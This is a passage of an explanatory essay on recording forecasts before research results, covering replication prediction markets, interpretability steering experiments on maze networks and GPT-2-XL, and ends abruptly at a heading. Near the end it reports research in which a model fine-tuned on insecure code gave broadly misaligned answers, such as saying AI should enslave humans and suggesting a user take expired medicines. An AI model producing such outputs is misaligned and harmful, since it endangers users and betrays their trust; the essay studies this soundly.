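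The method can detect a useful explanation. When Ning and colleagues wrote an explanation that described the true mechanism behind a result, the average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The models' own explanations apparently contained too little correct information to help.

Wen and colleagues had a similar experience when they trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing an idea. It got only 48% of pairs right, far fewer than the version they had trained on outcomes alone. They suspect the reasoning was poor because the model started out close to chance. Anyone who asks a model for forecasts should therefore track how often they are right, even when its reasons sound sensible.

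## Prediction markets on research results

In a prediction market, people bet on a study's result, so a careless forecast can cost them money, whereas people who answer a forecast survey lose little by being wrong. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims. He thought universities rewarded academics more for telling a good story than for being right. He wanted a scientist to gain little credit for a claim everyone already accepted and more for one that others had doubted before they saw her evidence.

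One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Most geologists called it impossible and accepted it only in the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, which implies at least a 20% chance of being right. Instead of ridiculing or ignoring him, his opponents would have had to let the 20% estimate stand or bet enough money to push it down. But Wegener died in 1930, so he could have profited only if other people had begun to change their minds within fifteen years.

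Hanson also imagined a laboratory that pays for its research by betting. Traders give a 4% chance that the neutrino, a very light particle, has more than a certain mass. The laboratory spends about $300,000 on a secret measurement and concludes that the chance is at most 0.1%. It bets against the higher mass, publishes its result, waits for the price of a bet on the higher mass to fall, and then sells its own bets. It makes $400,000 on the bets, more than the measurement cost.

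### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the study has a 70% chance of replicating should value the contract at 70 cents. If the price is 50 cents, she expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% sells, which pushes it down. When nobody wants to trade any more, the price roughly summarizes what the traders believe, with more weight on the beliefs of those who have more money or are more willing to risk it.

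With few traders, a buyer may wait days for a seller. Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. It sets the price by the formula

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1),

where s is the number of contracts it has sold minus the number it has bought back. The organizer chooses b, the liquidity parameter. A larger b means that traders have to spend more to move the price.

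Let b be 100. Before anyone trades, s is 0 and the price is 50%. To move it to 70%, a trader has to buy about 85 contracts. The price rises as she buys, so she pays about 60 cents each on average, or $51 in total. If the study replicates, the contracts pay $85 and she gains $34. If it fails, she loses her $51. In both cases,

profit = b × ln(new price of what happened / old price of what happened).

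If the study replicates, her profit is 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 34. If it fails, her profit is 100 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −51, because the price of failure has fallen from 50% to 30%. In both cases, her profit is b, here 100, times the improvement in the logarithmic score, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits.

Like that score, the market maker rewards honesty. The table shows the choices open to a trader who believes the chance is 70%.

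| She moves the price from 50% to | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if the study replicates | Profit she expects on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | $22 | $18 | $6.1 |
| 70% | 85 | $51 | $34 | $8.2 |
| 80% | 139 | $92 | $47 | $5.4 |

A trader does best by moving the price to her own probability estimate and stopping there. The organizer subsidizes the market but can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. Each trader gains or loses according to how much she improved or worsened the previous price, so the gains and losses add up to the improvement of the final price over the first.

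### Betting on replications

Marginal Revolution's post *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an account of how economists came to try Hanson's idea on psychology. Anna Dreber was having drinks with her husband, Johan Almenberg, and their roommate, Thomas Pfeiffer. She mentioned a study she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true" and wondered how good her instincts were. Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper.

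Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were replicating. Participants first estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey, then received $100 each to trade with. The market maker's liquidity parameter, b, was set to 100. A contract paid out if the replication found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. One original study had reported a negative result, so its contract paid out if the replication found no significant effect.

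Of the 41 replications completed in time, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the prices correctly forecast 29 of the 41 results (71%). The survey averages correctly forecast 23 of 40 (58%), and weighting the answers by people's self-rated expertise lowered this to 20. The prices' 71% is close to the roughly 69% expected if each price had been the true probability of success.

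Replicability-Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a blog post that reanalyzes the data, judges the markets less favorably. Someone who always bet on failure would have been right about 25 of the 41 studies, and the prices did not do significantly better. The second set of markets also did much worse than the first. But always betting on failure looks good partly because we now know that most of the studies failed. The average price was 55%, so the traders did not know this.

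Dreber and colleagues wrote that the low replication rate "should not come as a surprise to the profession". The average market price of 55% implied about 23 successes in 41 studies, and there were 16, so the traders were too optimistic but had expected many failures. It is less clear whether the profession had expected them, because the traders were recruited through mailing lists connected with open science and with the replication project. Readers of those lists were probably more skeptical than most psychologists.

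They also used the prices to work out how plausible each hypothesis had been before anyone tested it. Suppose that a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the original direction. A price of 55% then implies a probability p that the effect is real, where

0.9p + 0.025(1 − p) = 0.55,

which gives p = 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the original study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, its positive result multiplied the odds by 16. The odds beforehand were therefore about 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 9%. (These inputs are invented.) Dreber and colleagues' median estimate was also 9%, which would make the typical published finding a considerable surprise.

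The 9% estimate depends heavily on how the original researchers behaved. If they tried several analyses and raised their chance of a false alarm to 20%, the positive result multiplied the odds by only 4, and the probability beforehand was about 27%. Gelman (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, a blog post named after the paper, objects to treating such hypotheses as simply true or false, since an effect may be large in one group of people and tiny in another. This objection applies to the 9% but not to the market prices, because the contracts paid out on the result of a replication, which anyone could check.

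*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 economics experiments, and 11 replicated. Market prices and survey averages each predicted 11 of the 18 outcomes correctly, the same number as if they had predicted that every experiment would replicate. The average market price implied a 75% chance of replication, well above the 61% that replicated.

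Camerer and his colleagues (2018) then repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. They worried that earlier replications had been too small, because published studies tend to exaggerate effects. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting the original effect has about a 37% chance of detecting an effect half as large. So when the first replication of a study failed, they collected more data, until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Thirteen studies replicated. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), the effects were about 50% smaller than in the original studies. This time, market prices and survey averages each correctly predicted 18 of the 21 results.

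### Prices and survey averages from the same people

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these projects with Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories retested each finding. It counted survey answers only from people who also traded, and left out one psychology study that had no survey answers.

| Project | Studies that replicated | Average price | Average survey answer | Prices right | Survey averages right |
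|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 15 of 40 | 56% | 55% | 28 | 23 |
| Economics | 11 of 18 | 75% | 71% | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 11 of 24 | 64% | 65% | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 13 of 21 | 63% | 61% | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 50 of 103 | 63% | 61% | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

Gordon and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between market prices (73%) and survey averages (66%; p = 0.29), but their test treated the two sets of forecasts as unrelated. Their counts imply that prices and survey averages pointed the same way for 92 of the 103 studies, and that prices were correct for 9 of the other 11. Testing only those 11 gives p ≈ 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

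Prices outperform survey averages more clearly when the size of each error counts. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.384 for prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The Brier scores that Gordon (2019) reported on a conference poster are closer, at 0.192 for prices and 0.205 for survey averages.

Much of the market's advantage over the survey comes from how the survey answers were combined. Averages of survey answers tend to be closer to the middle than market prices are. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of people who gave a study more than a 50% chance, the survey's average error fell to 0.39, almost as low as the market's. Traders may also have benefited from having already thought about every study for the survey. But people may answer the survey more carefully if they know they will soon bet on the same studies.

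Both methods were right more often when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Only 3 of the 31 studies with prices below 50% replicated, while 25 of the studies with higher prices failed to replicate. Some of those failures may have been real effects that the smaller replications missed.

Later projects have had similar or weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision making, 16 of which replicated. Market prices and survey averages each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for prices and 0.26 for the survey, but with so few studies the difference could be due to chance. The researchers doubt whether the small gain in accuracy is worth the cost of running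 a market.

A much larger project collected forecasts for 3,000 social science papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) uses 37 replications to compare surveys and markets with structured group discussions. The surveys and markets classified 73% correctly and the discussions 68%. Given one study that replicated and one that did not, either method would have assigned the first a higher probability about 76% of the time. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organizers set the markets' opening prices from the original p-values. Those opening prices were right 76% of the time, the survey averages 72%, and the final prices 69%, so trading did not visibly improve on the p-values.

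In the pooled data from 103 studies, about 74% of those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with about 28% of the others. A rule that predicted success only for the first group would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market prices. Replicability-Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* likewise finds that simple statistical rules do nearly as well as markets and are much easier to use. However, a researcher planning a new experiment can't use this rule because she has no earlier p-value.

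### Objections to markets

Shortly after the psychology markets, Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that the only way to get real information about a hypothesis is to run an experiment. Most traders have not run one, so they contribute only opinions. Those opinions did contain some information, since prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58 in the pooled data, but much of that information may already have been in the published p-values. The objection has less force if the organizer wants to find out what a field expected, because that requires collecting opinions.

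A few people can control the price in a thinly traded market. With b = 100, one participant who staked her whole $100 could move a price from 50% to 82%. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argues that with very few traders his market maker works as a scoring rule, so even a lone trader has reason to report her true credence. Readers may still mistake one person's honest forecast for a consensus, so organizers should publish the number of traders next to the price. Dreber and colleagues' markets averaged about 27 traders. Raising b makes the price harder for one person to move, but it also increases the organizer's maximum loss.

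Insiders who already know the result can easily profit by betting on it. In Hanson's neutrino story this is desirable, because the laboratory's secret bets bring the price closer to the truth and pay for the measurement. But it is a serious problem if the market is meant to record what people expected, because the price then partly reflects the answer. Dreber and colleagues barred people from betting on replications they were helping to run. When the first set of markets closed, the replicating researchers already knew eight of the results, but they had agreed to keep them secret. An organizer who can't rely on such promises can close the market before anyone has seen the data.

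If a contract pays a dollar when a replication's p-value is below 0.05, it pays in full at 0.049 and nothing at 0.051, although the evidence is almost the same. The choice of measure also matters. Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), applied thirteen measures of success to one collection of replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Traders have to forecast whichever measure the organizer chose. Eight of Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 contracts depended on several tests at once, and in some cases the overall conclusion about a study didn't match its contract's payout. A strict rule prevents arguments over money, but it narrows the question traders are answering. An organizer who cares about the size of an effect should open a contract on the size.

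Traders see the current price before they bet, and may anchor on it too heavily. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour. The early traders may have already had most of the available information, or later traders may have deferred to them. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but someone with only a vague doubt may decide that the others know better. The replication projects surveyed people before trading began, which at least recorded what they thought before they saw a price.

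Replications are expensive, so Dreber and colleagues suggested using market prices to decide which ones to run, but this can distort the prices. Suppose a laboratory will repeat only studies priced below 50% and will refund all bets on the others. A study is priced at 40%, and a trader has good reason to think it has an 80% chance of replicating. If she pushes the price to 80%, the laboratory drops the study and refunds her bets, so she earns nothing. She does better by stopping just under 50%, which leaves the price too low.

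Even if everyone bets honestly, the laboratory never learns how the studies it skipped would have turned out. It can address both this and the incentive to bet dishonestly by giving every study some chance of selection and raising the stakes on those less likely to be selected. If a study has a 10% chance of being run, the laboratory multiplies the gains and losses on it by ten, so that accurate bets are worth as much on average as if the study were certain to run. Dreber and colleagues also mention a simpler design, in which the laboratory picks studies at random after the market closes. Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, selected replications by price. Their prices for 41 studies had a correlation of 0.90 with the average survey answers, so a survey would have ranked the studies in much the same order.

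### The group's expectation and one's own

Prediction market prices are good evidence against the claim that everyone already knew a result. If a contract paying $1 for the result cost 30 cents the day before it came out, anyone making that claim has to explain why the people who knew weren't buying. Interpretability researchers created a public record of this kind when they opened markets on the website Manifold about steering the language model GPT-2.

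A market price does not record what an individual researcher expected. If the price was 55%, she may have thought 20% or 90%, and after the result she can remember either. Even her own trades are a poor record. If she believed 95% but was willing to risk only $51, she moved the price from 50% to 70%, as someone who believed 70% would have done. If she agreed with a price of 90%, she had no reason to trade. If the study then failed, she was badly wrong, but her account shows no loss, and she can easily come to believe that she stayed out because she had doubts.

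She should therefore write down her own credence and reasons before she looks at the price. The two numbers are also more useful together. Suppose she gave a result 80% and it did not occur. If the price was 40%, other traders had doubts she didn't, and she should find out what they knew. If the price was 85%, they were about as wrong as she was, and asking them why they expected the result is less likely to reveal her mistake.

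## Advance predictions in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a trained neural network, often by changing some of its internal numbers and watching how its behavior changes. A few have published their expectations, or asked readers for theirs, before the results came out.

### The mouse and the cheese

In early 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and a small team studied a network that other researchers had trained to move a simulated mouse through mazes. The network takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs the mouse's next step. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network received a reward when the mouse reached the cheese.

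A network could earn that reward by learning to head for the cheese, by learning to head for the top-right corner, or by some mixture of the two. The team found out which by putting the cheese elsewhere. Many of the new mazes contain a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The team was also testing shard theory, the idea that trained agents have several goals, each active in certain situations, instead of one fixed objective.

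In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout (Turner's online name) asked readers to forecast the team's findings before the team published them. Each team member had recorded predictions throughout the project. Turner wrote that they did this to reduce the self-delusion that comes from hindsight bias, and to notice which results they could foresee and which surprised them.

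He also tried to keep readers from guessing the results from the announcement itself. Researchers are less likely to share failed experiments, so a reader who hears that results are coming can guess that something worked. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers to infer nothing from his sharing them.

### What readers expected

One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen squares by hand-editing a small share of the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The edits had to work in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes. Readers gave a probability for each of several limits on the share of activations edited, and one for "not possible". Another question was whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on the situation, or something weirder.

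| Reader | Editing at most 0.01% is enough | Editing at most 10% is enough | Not possible | Single objective | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 25% | 75% | no number | no number | no number |
| B | 35% | 90% | 7% | 0.5% | no number | 99% |
| C | 10% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 1% | 90% | no number | 80% | 15% | 5% |

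Readers A and B disagreed sharply about whether the edits were possible. Reader A had talked to the team about its results and tried to ignore that conversation when answering. Fischhoff's students found it hard to ignore what they already knew.

About halfway through the network, the team found grids of activations that track where the cheese is, each like a coarse map of the maze. By setting just one activation in such a grid to a high value, the team could often redirect the mouse to the matching place. That is one of 32,768 activations at that layer, or about 0.003%, well under the smallest limit on the list.

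Reader B clearly seems to have made the best prediction. If the edit counts as a success, Reader B had given it a probability of 35%, which is 1.5 bits of surprise, and Reader A had given it 15%, or 2.7 bits. Reader E should be the most surprised, at 6.6 bits. Reader E was nearly sure that editing 10% of the activations would be enough, but gave an edit of 0.01% only a 1% chance.

However, the team described its control over the mouse as limited, and "often" could mean more or less than 75% of mazes. If the edits worked in only 60% of mazes and nobody could do better, the right answer would be "not possible". Reader A, who thought 75% was too much to expect, would then have 0.4 bits of surprise, and Reader B would have 3.8. The two readers' scores therefore depend on the 75% threshold, which an informal summary of the findings can easily leave out.

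Another reader wrote free-form predictions instead of filling in the list. They were 80% confident that the team could send the mouse anywhere in very small mazes by editing less than 10% of the activations, and 75% confident that it could not easily send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large ones. Turner later reported that the mouse tended to be harder to redirect in smaller mazes, and that he didn't know why. Both predictions concern absolute success rates, so this doesn't refute either one, but the reader evidently expected small mazes to be easier, which was wrong.

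### "We will conclude that"

Two of the questions began with "We will conclude that". In one, readers had to give the chance that the team would conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one that roughly pursues the cheese and one that pursues the corner. Reader B refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The readers who answered, including Reader A, gave between 60% and 85%. The other question was about whether further training was a more promising way to change the mouse's behavior than editing, and Reader A asked what "we will conclude" meant there.

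Reader B had a good point. A forecast of what a team will conclude is partly a forecast about the team:

P(they conclude it) = P(true) × P(they conclude it if true) + P(false) × P(they conclude it if false).

Suppose a reader gives the idea of two sub-policies a 40% chance of being true. She thinks the team will certainly look for them, and will announce them 90% of the time if they exist and 50% of the time if they don't. Her answer should be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. Someone who sees only the 66% will think she found the idea fairly likely. When the team does announce two sub-policies, her credence that they exist should rise only to 0.36 / 0.66, or about 55%. (These numbers are invented.)

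The question about the network's goals has the same difficulty, though less obviously. Shard theory had led the team to expect several goals that depend on the situation, and the team looked for them and believes it found them. Reader E, who had given 80% to a single objective, can accept this as a miss or say that "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise to the corner" is one objective with a condition. Reader B declined to give a number for several goals because the answer depended on the definition.

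Other questions on the list could be answered by measurement. Besides choosing a step, the network estimates how much reward it can expect from each square. One question was how often its most probable step leads to the square with the highest estimate. Reader B gave an 85% chance that this happens at least 75% of the time at decision squares, and Reader C gave a 20% chance. A short program can count how often it happens, so the readers could settle their disagreement without asking the team for its opinion.

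### The missing retrospective

TurnTrout promised that the team would later publish its own answers to his questions in a retrospective post. The forum's list of later posts and comments that link to the questions includes the team's main findings and an April Fools' post that claims to confirm shard theory, but no retrospective. He may have published the answers somewhere else. If he didn't, readers can learn what Reader B expected but not what the team expected, even though the team had collected its own predictions.

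The team's members could still have benefited privately by rereading their predictions. Turner wrote soon after the results that he had found shard theory very helpful throughout the project but had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved. He thought the answer would depend on his recorded predictions and reasoning. That is a sensible use for them, and the assessment is better made before memories of the project fade.

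### Turner's bets on steering

The team also made several predictions about a simpler way of changing the mouse's behavior. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and called the difference the cheese vector. For example, if a toy network had two activations, with values of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). If the activations were later (0, 0), subtracting the vector would make them (−1, −1), and the network would continue from those values. In the real network, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse more or less ignore the cheese.

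The team computed the vector with the mouse at the starting square but subtracted it wherever the mouse went. This makes the result less trivial than it may seem, because subtracting the vector only at the starting square would have given the network the activations of a maze with no cheese.

Turner hoped that the same trick would work on language models. A teammate objected that if the idea were so good, the maze network ought to have more than one such vector. Turner agreed, and decided that he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. After five minutes of thought, he came up with a vector that should attract the mouse to the top-right corner. He gave his first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked, which amounts to 1.7 bits of surprise. More usefully, he had decided beforehand what a failure would mean for his larger idea, so a failure would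 have been harder to dismiss as bad luck.

He next made a prediction about 14 sister networks, which the original researchers had trained with the cheese in blocks of other sizes. He had avoided looking at their results so that he could test himself. He gave an 80% chance that subtracting the cheese vector would obviously work on at least 7 of them. It worked on 12. Of the remaining two, one seldom goes toward the cheese, so its result was ambiguous, and the other never goes out of its way for cheese.

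Turner concluded that he had been "a bit too pessimistic", but his record doesn't really support this. He gave 80% to at least 7 successes, which happened, and never said how likely he thought 12 were. The networks are so similar that the method would probably work on nearly all of them or nearly none, so "at least 7" and "at least 12" would deserve almost the same credence. He would have needed separate credences for, say, 0 to 3, 4 to 10 and 11 to 14 successes to find out whether he had been too pessimistic about the number.

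### Steering GPT-2-XL

Turner's team tried to steer GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Before describing what they found, Turner published his credence that steering a language model this way could quickly change a tendency like niceness without further training. He had started at 60%, lowered it to 35% on March 4, 2023, and raised it to 65% on March 9 after seeing further results and learning of related work. Because he kept all three numbers with their dates, readers can tell which one to compare with the final result.

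He then gave readers a list of questions. He noted next to the general ones that the team would resolve them by "qualitative judgment". Three readers gave nearly complete answers. The team reported its results in May.

| Claim | Readers' credences | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| The method works for at least one vector | 85%, 90%, 95% | It worked for several, including love, anger and weddings |
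| If edits work well, they can be combined | 70%, 80%, 60% | They seemed to combine in brief tests |
| If edits work, they are hard to make without substantial damage to the model's abilities | 50%, 25%, 25% | Well-chosen edits did little damage |
| The team will claim a vector for "love" | 80%, 70%, 70% | It found one |
| The team will claim a vector for "accepting death" | 80%, 20%, 70% | It found a "want to die" vector |
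| The team will claim a vector for "speaking French" | 85%, 80%, 95% | It found none after about an hour's work |

To make the model more loving, the team ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by five, and added the resulting vector partway through the network while the model continued a different text. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with insults, but with the vector added, it wrote that the other person was wonderful.

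French was the readers' clearest miss. They had given failure probabilities of 15%, 20% and 5%, so the result carried 2.7, 2.3 and 4.3 bits of surprise. But GPT-2 can barely write French. After the results came out, another researcher built a vector from dozens of sentences that begin in English and end in French, and a smaller version of GPT-2 then produced something that looked like French but made little sense. The readers' forecasts still count as misses, because they were predicting what the team would claim. However, a reader who had expected French to work because steering works should now attribute part of the failure to the model rather than all of it to the method.

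"Accepting death" would be harder to score. With the vector added, the model wrote that death is inevitable and part of life, but a few lines later it suggested that readers accept their fate as an immortal being. The reader who gave it 20% could reasonably argue about whether this counts.

How convincing such examples look also depends on how many outputs the researchers chose them from. The team stated that it had mostly shown the best of three outputs, and the best of 30 for its opening example. Suppose a steered model writes something convincing 30% of the time. The best of three outputs will then be convincing 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time, and the best of 30 almost always. Anyone who predicts that "the examples will look convincing" therefore needs to know how the researchers will choose them.

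As well as giving examples, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Adding a "weddings" vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity by about 12% on sentences about weddings and by under 1% on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by about 13% on the others. One reader had told Turner that the question about damage to the model's abilities was too vague for a meaningful probability, and suggested specific benchmarks and thresholds. A limit such as "perplexity on unrelated text rises by less than 2%" would have met that request.

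Another reader dealt with the vagueness differently, saying that their answers predicted how Turner would resolve the questions, not how well the techniques would work in the future. That reader thought steering would very probably work once researchers had figured it out, but was less sure about a first attempt. Without this note, later readers could have mistaken the credences for doubts about the method.

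### The Manifold markets

A reader, Martin Randall, made prediction markets for the questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Turner replied that he had chosen not to make any himself because he worried that readers would anchor on the market price. He also hadn't planned to resolve any markets, because that would prevent people who read his post later from registering a prediction.

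Randall answered that readers could write down their own credences before following the link. He had linked to the group of markets instead of to each one, partly so that people could predict independently. He wanted the market prices because he did not know how much weight to give each commenter, and he hoped the prices would give him a sense of which results would surprise the group.

Turner wanted the exercise to help as many people as possible find out what they themselves believed, which a market price somewhat hinders. Randall wanted one number for the group, and three comments below a blog post are a poor substitute for that. Collecting private answers before opening trading, as with the replication markets, would have served both aims.

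The team eventually resolved the markets in an appendix to its report on GPT-2-XL, so the inventors of the method decided whether it had worked. Their published findings leave little doubt about some of the questions, because they reported success with "love" and failure with French. But on whether edits combine well, traders had to rely on the team's opinion of its own brief tests.

The markets also kept Turner's earlier name for the method, "algebraic value editing". He later phased it out because it seemed pretentious to claim to edit a model's values when nobody knows what those are. A trader who bet that "value editing works" could win if GPT-2-XL started writing about weddings, which few people would call a change of values.

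The report also contained a new forecast. Someone had proposed a harder test, in which a model is told to keep a secret unless the user supplies a password, and researchers look for a vector that makes it reveal the secret anyway. Turner put the chance that a competent team could do this within eight months at 65%. This claim is more demanding than one about weddings, but it can be shown false only if a competent team tries and fails, and it can't be scored if nobody tries.

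### Othello-GPT and sparse autoencoders

In the same month as the maze results, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a study of Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had tried to work out the position on the board from the network's activations using probes, which are small programs that learn to read information out of activations. A complicated probe could do this, but a linear probe, which just takes a weighted sum of the activations, did badly.

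This result seemed to conflict with a hypothesis Nanda favored, that networks usually represent features as directions, which a weighted sum can read. The hypothesis gave him reason to expect that a linear representation existed and that the earlier probes, which looked for black and white pieces, had looked for the wrong thing. He found that the network instead tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move.

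Simple algebra explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the network stores m as a direction, a probe can read m with one fixed weight. But a black piece has m = +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on m gives its color. Nanda also changed the network's moves by pushing its activations along the directions he had found, although editing two squares at once worked less well.

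His hypothesis had a real chance of failing here, so the result is better evidence than finding a linear representation where everyone expected one. But the hypothesis states only what he expected, not how confident he was. A researcher who is 60% sure that a linear representation exists would look for it, as would one who is 95% sure, so readers can't distinguish the two unless they write down their probabilities before the search.

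In 2024, when Anthropic was about to publish a paper on sparse autoencoders, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things the paper might achieve and gave a probability for each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. When the paper came out, Casper scored his predictions. The paper had achieved everything he had thought more likely than not, and nothing else on the list. He still wrote that it fell short of his expectations.

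These two verdicts are compatible because they come from different calculations. Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and took away p points for each thing it did not, where p was his credence. The total is

number of achievements − sum of all the credences,

or what the paper achieved minus what he expected on average. Suppose a forecaster gives three easy achievements 90% each and seven harder ones 10% each. She expects 3.4 achievements. If the paper manages only the three easy ones, it scores −0.4, although her own average Brier score is an excellent 0.01. (These credences are invented, but Casper's total was also below zero.) A list of this kind therefore lets a researcher grade the work as well as herself. The grade depends on what she puts on the list, since adding more ambitious goals at 10% each lowers the score of any paper that doesn't reach them.

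Sparse autoencoders have since had mixed success. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave work on the autoencoders lower priority.

### When a correct forecast leaves the mechanism open

A reader who predicted that steering would work may still be wrong about why. One commenter suggested that the top-right vector changes the maze network's perception of the maze rather than its goals. The team had made the vector by comparing an ordinary maze with one that had an open path leading higher up, so adding it might make the network perceive such a path. Both explanations imply that the mouse will head for the corner, so Turner's successful 30% prediction doesn't distinguish between them.

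Subtracting the vector might distinguish the two explanations. If the vector represents a desire for the corner, subtracting it should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner. If it represents a path, subtracting it in a maze that has no such path should do nothing. Turner had found that subtracting it had little effect, which favors the path explanation. But the commenter already knew this result when proposing that explanation, so it did not test a prediction made in advance. Another reader replied that the network might compute a desire for the corner from the path at a later layer, in which case subtracting the vector should still have had some effect. This reader suggested trying the edit at a later layer. Anyone who ran that experiment could first write down what each explanation implies.

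*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a vector can shift a model's outputs as intended without revealing which internal direction is responsible. For example, suppose a model has two activations and its later layers ignore the second. Adding (1, 0) then has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 5), and nobody can tell from the outputs which vector is the model's representation of honesty. Because a prediction about outputs can come true for either vector, a researcher who cares about the mechanism has to predict something else, such as what happens when she removes one direction and leaves the other.

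Turner was also puzzled that his edits didn't break the network by pushing its activations far from their usual values. Later researchers trying to delete a single concept from a model's activations got their best results by keeping the edited activations close to values that occur naturally. So the usual range seems to matter, at least for that task.

Yudkowsky will judge a Manifold market on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone has found a pattern or representation inside a large language model whose nature would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He gave an example in advance of a finding that would not count. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it could then give directions there from Berlin. Yudkowsky objected that AI pioneers could have stored the tower's location as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome), and that the researchers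 hadn't shown how the model works out the directions, which might have been something new.

Traders learn much more from an example of a near miss than from the word "unfamiliar". The outcome still depends on Yudkowsky's judgment, so a price of 30% could mean that traders doubt the field will discover anything new, or that they doubt he will be impressed.

### Advice from the participants

TurnTrout wrote that nobody should think worse of a person who predicts wrongly than of one who doesn't predict at all, and promised some respect to anyone who answered. This reassurance matters more in public than in a private log, because a researcher who expects ridicule for a wrong prediction will stay silent or choose easy questions. He also told readers to copy the questions and fill them in before looking at anyone else's answers. He preferred public comments to private documents. One reader who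 had answered in a separate document later copied some of the answers into a comment, worried that scattered documents would make it hard to know what the community had expected.

Another reader was glad that the maze team had recorded predictions but asked whether it had also written down what it expected both if a given assumption held and if that assumption failed. The assumption most at risk was shard theory. The team could have written one credence for "a single edited activation will redirect the mouse" if shard theory is right and another if it is wrong. If the two credences had been close, the team would have known before running the experiment that a success would provide little evidence about the theory.

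## Forecasts collected before AI safety results were published

Turner's readers knew he had results to announce, so they could guess that something had worked. The team that discovered emergent misalignment avoided this problem by asking other researchers about possible results without revealing which were real.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery, first released in February 2025. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise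 for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicines. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% when the newer GPT-4.1 was trained the same way.

The team found this by accident. Jan Betley has explained that they had trained these models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe its own behavior. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether this was true. They couldn't have preregistered a finding they weren't looking for, but before releasing it they could still ask other people what they would have expected.

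### A survey with decoys

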